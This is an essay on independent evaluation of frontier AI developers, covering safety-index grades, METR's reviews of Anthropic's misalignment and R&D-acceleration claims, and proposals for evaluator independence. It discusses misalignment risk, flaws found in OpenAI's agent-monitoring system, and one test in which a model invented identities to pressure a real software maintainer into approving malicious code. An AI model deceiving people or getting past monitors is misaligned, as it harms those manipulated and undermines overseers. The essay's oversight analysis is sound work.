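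The panel's outlook matters more. Several members have long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, and one of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. A panel that thought such risks were remote would probably have graded Existential Safety less harshly or left it out. Without that category, Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9 and OpenAI's from 2.28 to about 2.4, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

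The institute replies that it chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agree or a few strict graders pull the averages down. Publishing the grades without names would show which is true. A second panel would also help, given how much sustainability raters disagree about the same company.

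The institute has also received money from people who have warned about advanced AI. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave much more in 2021. Musk's company, xAI, now has an F, so his donation evidently didn't secure it a good grade. Low grades are also useful to the institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, because they support its case that companies can't regulate themselves. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but it is another reason to want the individual marks published.

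Finally, a low grade may not hurt a company. Investors withdrew money from one-globe funds, at least for nine months, which gave the funds' managers a reason to act. An AI company with a D has had no such visible loss, and after its D in December, xAI stopped answering questions, for whatever reason. Coming first may even bring undeserved praise. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, though the experts had given it a C+. The article's point was that the panel had also criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran.

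### What would count as steering

A company that answers a questionnaire has changed what it reports, but not necessarily how it builds, tests or releases models. To show that grades influence those practices, a grader would need an example of a company that changed one after a grade criticised it, with no law or lawsuit pushing for the same change. A statement from the company naming the grade as its reason would help, but companies like to appear responsive, so internal records from before the change would be more convincing.

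By that standard, there is good evidence, mainly from Stanford's second edition and the institute's questionnaire, that report cards get companies to disclose more. There is one plausible case of a changed disclosure policy, at Anthropic. The progress that the institute listed in its last two editions does not include any model that a company delayed or redesigned because of a grade.

The institute could test its own influence with little extra effort, since it already writes several recommendations for each company. It could write twice as many, publish a random half, and leave the rest with someone else in a sealed file for a year. If companies adopted 30% of the published recommendations and 10% of the sealed ones, publication probably caused the difference. If they adopted 30% of both, they were responding to laws, customers or their own plans instead.

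## Evaluators with inside access, and proposals to make their findings count

The panel behind the AI Safety Index must rely on the companies' own statements for much of what it grades. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has been able to check some of it. In October and November 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic that drew on nonpublic material. One covered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes, a danger known as misalignment. The other two covered how much AI was speeding up AI development, which could leave less time to find and fix such problems.

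### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made three main kinds of claim about misalignment. It said that the company's models probably lacked the ability to do serious harm in secret, and that they were very unlikely to have severe, hidden bad aims that were present in all contexts. It also said that Anthropic would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave, though it rated this only "somewhat likely" for the worst kind of hidden misalignment.

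Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) replied for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

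If a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited, the risk can rise quickly as models improve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe in secret, a 10% chance of having aims that would lead it to try, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause one and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

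This was a light review, in which METR worked only from the private version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions.

### Twice as fast, with most of the best evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have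 unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
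| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR said the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Scores are also getting closer to the benchmarks' maximum, and nobody knows how well the benchmarks track messier work.

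METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without that help. Anthropic researchers also said that AI could not yet contribute to the most important parts of training on its own, but they described early signs that it might soon do so.

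Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe it in general terms, which is more than a company's own report usually offers.

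Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer may have a good reason to cancel such a check. But the result would have been useful to anyone who wants to know whether a company uses its computing power as it promised, and no leaderboard can provide that information.

The finding still led many people to expect faster progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These people were relying on METR's reputation much as fund investors rely on Morningstar's, except that Morningstar's formula and the returns behind it are public.

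### Just under two, or just over

Anthropic's public report in August described AI's boost to its research as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unredacted text was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

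The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Measurements this rough can't settle whether the pace had more than doubled by October. If the uncertainty in METR's main estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 37% chance that it had. A developer can defend either answer with odds like that. Anthropic also wrote the threshold itself, and the August report lists an update to it. METR's access let it show how close the result was, but METR could not decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

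### What METR changed and what merely followed

Anthropic took several steps in 2026 that a reader might credit to METR.

| When | What Anthropic did | METR's likely part |
|---|---|---|
| March and May | Prepared revisions of two earlier risk reports | Large, since METR had reviewed the originals and then assessed the changes |
| 15 October | Announced employee-like access for METR | The autumn reviews can't have caused it, because they came out later |
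| 10 November | Said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Possible, since this came five days after METR's review |
| 30 November | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Unclear |

The revisions are the best evidence of influence. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to end up resembling the second. In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review of another report, in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

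METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of any public reports of such automation supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. The review therefore improved the argument but left the conclusion unchanged, and the expected revisions affected what Anthropic reported rather than what it built.

The November announcement is harder to interpret. In an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's doubt was about models that already existed in July. A company preparing to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons to disclose such information. METR may have led Anthropic to decide sooner, but Anthropic did not say so.

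There is less reason to credit METR with the training delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so even if METR played a large role, the time gained would be small.

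OpenAI provides a better case of an evaluator changing a developer's practice. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI evidently hadn't, though it might have found them itself eventually. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. A METR researcher had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and found weaknesses there too.

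### An outside test of OpenAI's own danger level

One result from Britain's AI Security Institute bears on a grade that OpenAI gave itself. OpenAI sorts its models' most dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as after release.

On 1 December 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. Both models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

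The test did not show that either model would succeed against a well-defended company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But nobody had planted a way into the network, so the result is more informative than success at a puzzle built to have a solution.

OpenAI had already chosen the more serious rating, so the institute only had to agree. METR's doubt about Anthropic's threshold is closer to the situation that worries critics, where an outsider suspects that a company has rated its own models too leniently. Neither evaluator could impose its own rating. The British institute has no customers or donors to please, but it still needed models with the safeguards removed, which the public can't get.

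### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs the AI company's employees to be willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

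Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. An employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens people who have done nothing wrong. The dispute did not prevent METR from publishing its findings on OpenAI's monitoring 13 days later, though the exercise had tested the system as it stood in July.

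Whoever is right, the case shows that this kind of access is fragile. METR's work at Anthropic relied on about 15 interviews, and a nervous employee can answer every question truthfully without mentioning the document the evaluator should have asked for. Agreeing in advance on clear rules for what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

### The price of being let in

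Anthropic's arrangement with METR is now a partial step toward such rules. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

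Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those of the October review. It is less clear how much more the public would have learned about the speed of research under them, since Anthropic might still have been able to redact some of the evidence it removed in November as details of its models.

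METR depends on AI developers more for access than for money. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. But several developers have given it access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The British fund platforms kept favouring their own funds after a ban on commissions, and an evaluator that takes no fees can likewise have other conflicts of interest.

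Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are another worry. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered "No". METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

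SE Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The October terms only partly address this, because Anthropic still decides whether to continue the arrangement. Six full-time evaluators could do about eleven times as much work in a year as went into the November assessment. But placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people who understand frontier models well and don't work for the companies that build them. Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which helps with staffing. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

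Evaluation can also create risks. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. During a test by the British institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

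### Who would choose, who would pay and what would follow

Nothing has to happen when METR finds a problem. A developer that cares only about money will heed a finding only if:

chance that the evaluator finds the problem × cost to the developer if it does > gain from ignoring the problem

If releasing a model early is worth $1 billion to a developer and evaluators find half of all serious problems, a bad finding has to cost the developer more than $2 billion to deter early release. A critical paragraph in a METR report is unlikely to cost that much. Most reform proposals try to raise the cost, make the evaluator less dependent on the developer, or both.

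| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer loses its certificate |
| Insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer charges more or refuses cover |
| Pooled funding | The pool, perhaps by lot | All developers, through a levy | A regulator decides |
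| Crash-test ratings | The rater | Insurers, donors or taxpayers | The public sees a low rating |
| Amodei's November plan | A law would have to say | A law would have to say | The government could block risky training |

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue for licensed verifiers. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private firms to achieve them, and require developers to hire one of these firms. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that let dangerous products through would lose its licence. SB 813, a California bill that did not pass in 2025, would have given developers certified by such verifiers some protection from lawsuits.

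But developers can choose the most lenient verifier, as bond issuers can with credit raters. The government could limit this by re-testing a sample of certified models, though it would then need many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

An insurer has more reason to be strict, because it loses money when it underestimates a danger. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, launched in 2025 to combine safety standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. The approach suits common accidents best, because a disaster can cost far more than the insurer covers. Suppose an insurer covers losses up to $500 million, and a better audit would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The audit is worth $5 million a year to the insurer. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the audit is worth $1 billion a year to society, 200 times what the insurer has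 reason to spend on it.

The evidence for pooled funding is unusually good, though it comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Auditors hired this way tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

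The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pooled pay would achieve alone. The regulator could already punish polluters, so honest reports could have consequences. A second inspector can also repeat a chimney measurement much more easily than a judgement about whether a model has hidden aims. The pool of AI evaluators might be too small for random assignment to make much difference, because only one or two might know how to test for a given danger.

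Crash tests show that public ratings can make products safer without any legal penalty. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a harder test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars did acceptably or better, and manufacturers strengthened later designs. But they mainly improved the side being tested. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did as well on that side.

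That institute can buy the cars it tests from a dealer. An AI rater that tests only public versions of a model can't learn how the model behaves without its safeguards or what its developer does internally. Unlike cars, models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A crash-test scheme for AI would therefore need a right to inside access as well as a budget.

### What the law requires so far

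Of the five plans, only Amodei's would let the government stop a model before it is built. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside developers, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If developers kept choosing their own evaluators under such a law, the evaluators would still depend on the developers they assess, with more at stake.

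The power to block training looks like a change of emphasis. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the bill would override important state laws and set a very high bar for the federal government to stop a dangerous system. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The draft was a variant of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act was law at the end of October.

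Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have also voluntarily pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to bring in independent evaluators for the models that pose the most serious risks, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. The developer still picks the evaluator. The Union can fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

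### The case against evaluation regimes

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost of evaluations gives this concern some support, because a $20 million evaluation adds 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 10% to those of one that spends $200 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does from its strictest duties, or have their evaluations paid for from a pool. Neither remedy would stop large developers from influencing which tests the law requires.

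SE Gyges fears that a weak check will prevent a stronger one, because officials who see evaluators working inside a company may conclude that someone is handling the problem, even though the evaluators can't compel anything. Anthropic and Amodei have both compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and their agency can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

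Testing may also come too late. In its January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and thieves may steal it in that time. This is an argument for involving evaluators throughout development, and against any law that requires only a test before launch.

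Stronger penalties could leave evaluators less well informed. METR learned about the private estimate of just under two because Anthropic showed it the document. If such a figure could halt a training run, the company's lawyers would have good reason to stop staff from writing it down, and staff would be more careful in interviews. Bank supervisors face the same reluctance, which is why the law entitles them to see a bank's books. A law that lets a government block training because of an evaluator's findings would need to give the evaluator a similar right to documents and data, and protect the employees who explain them.
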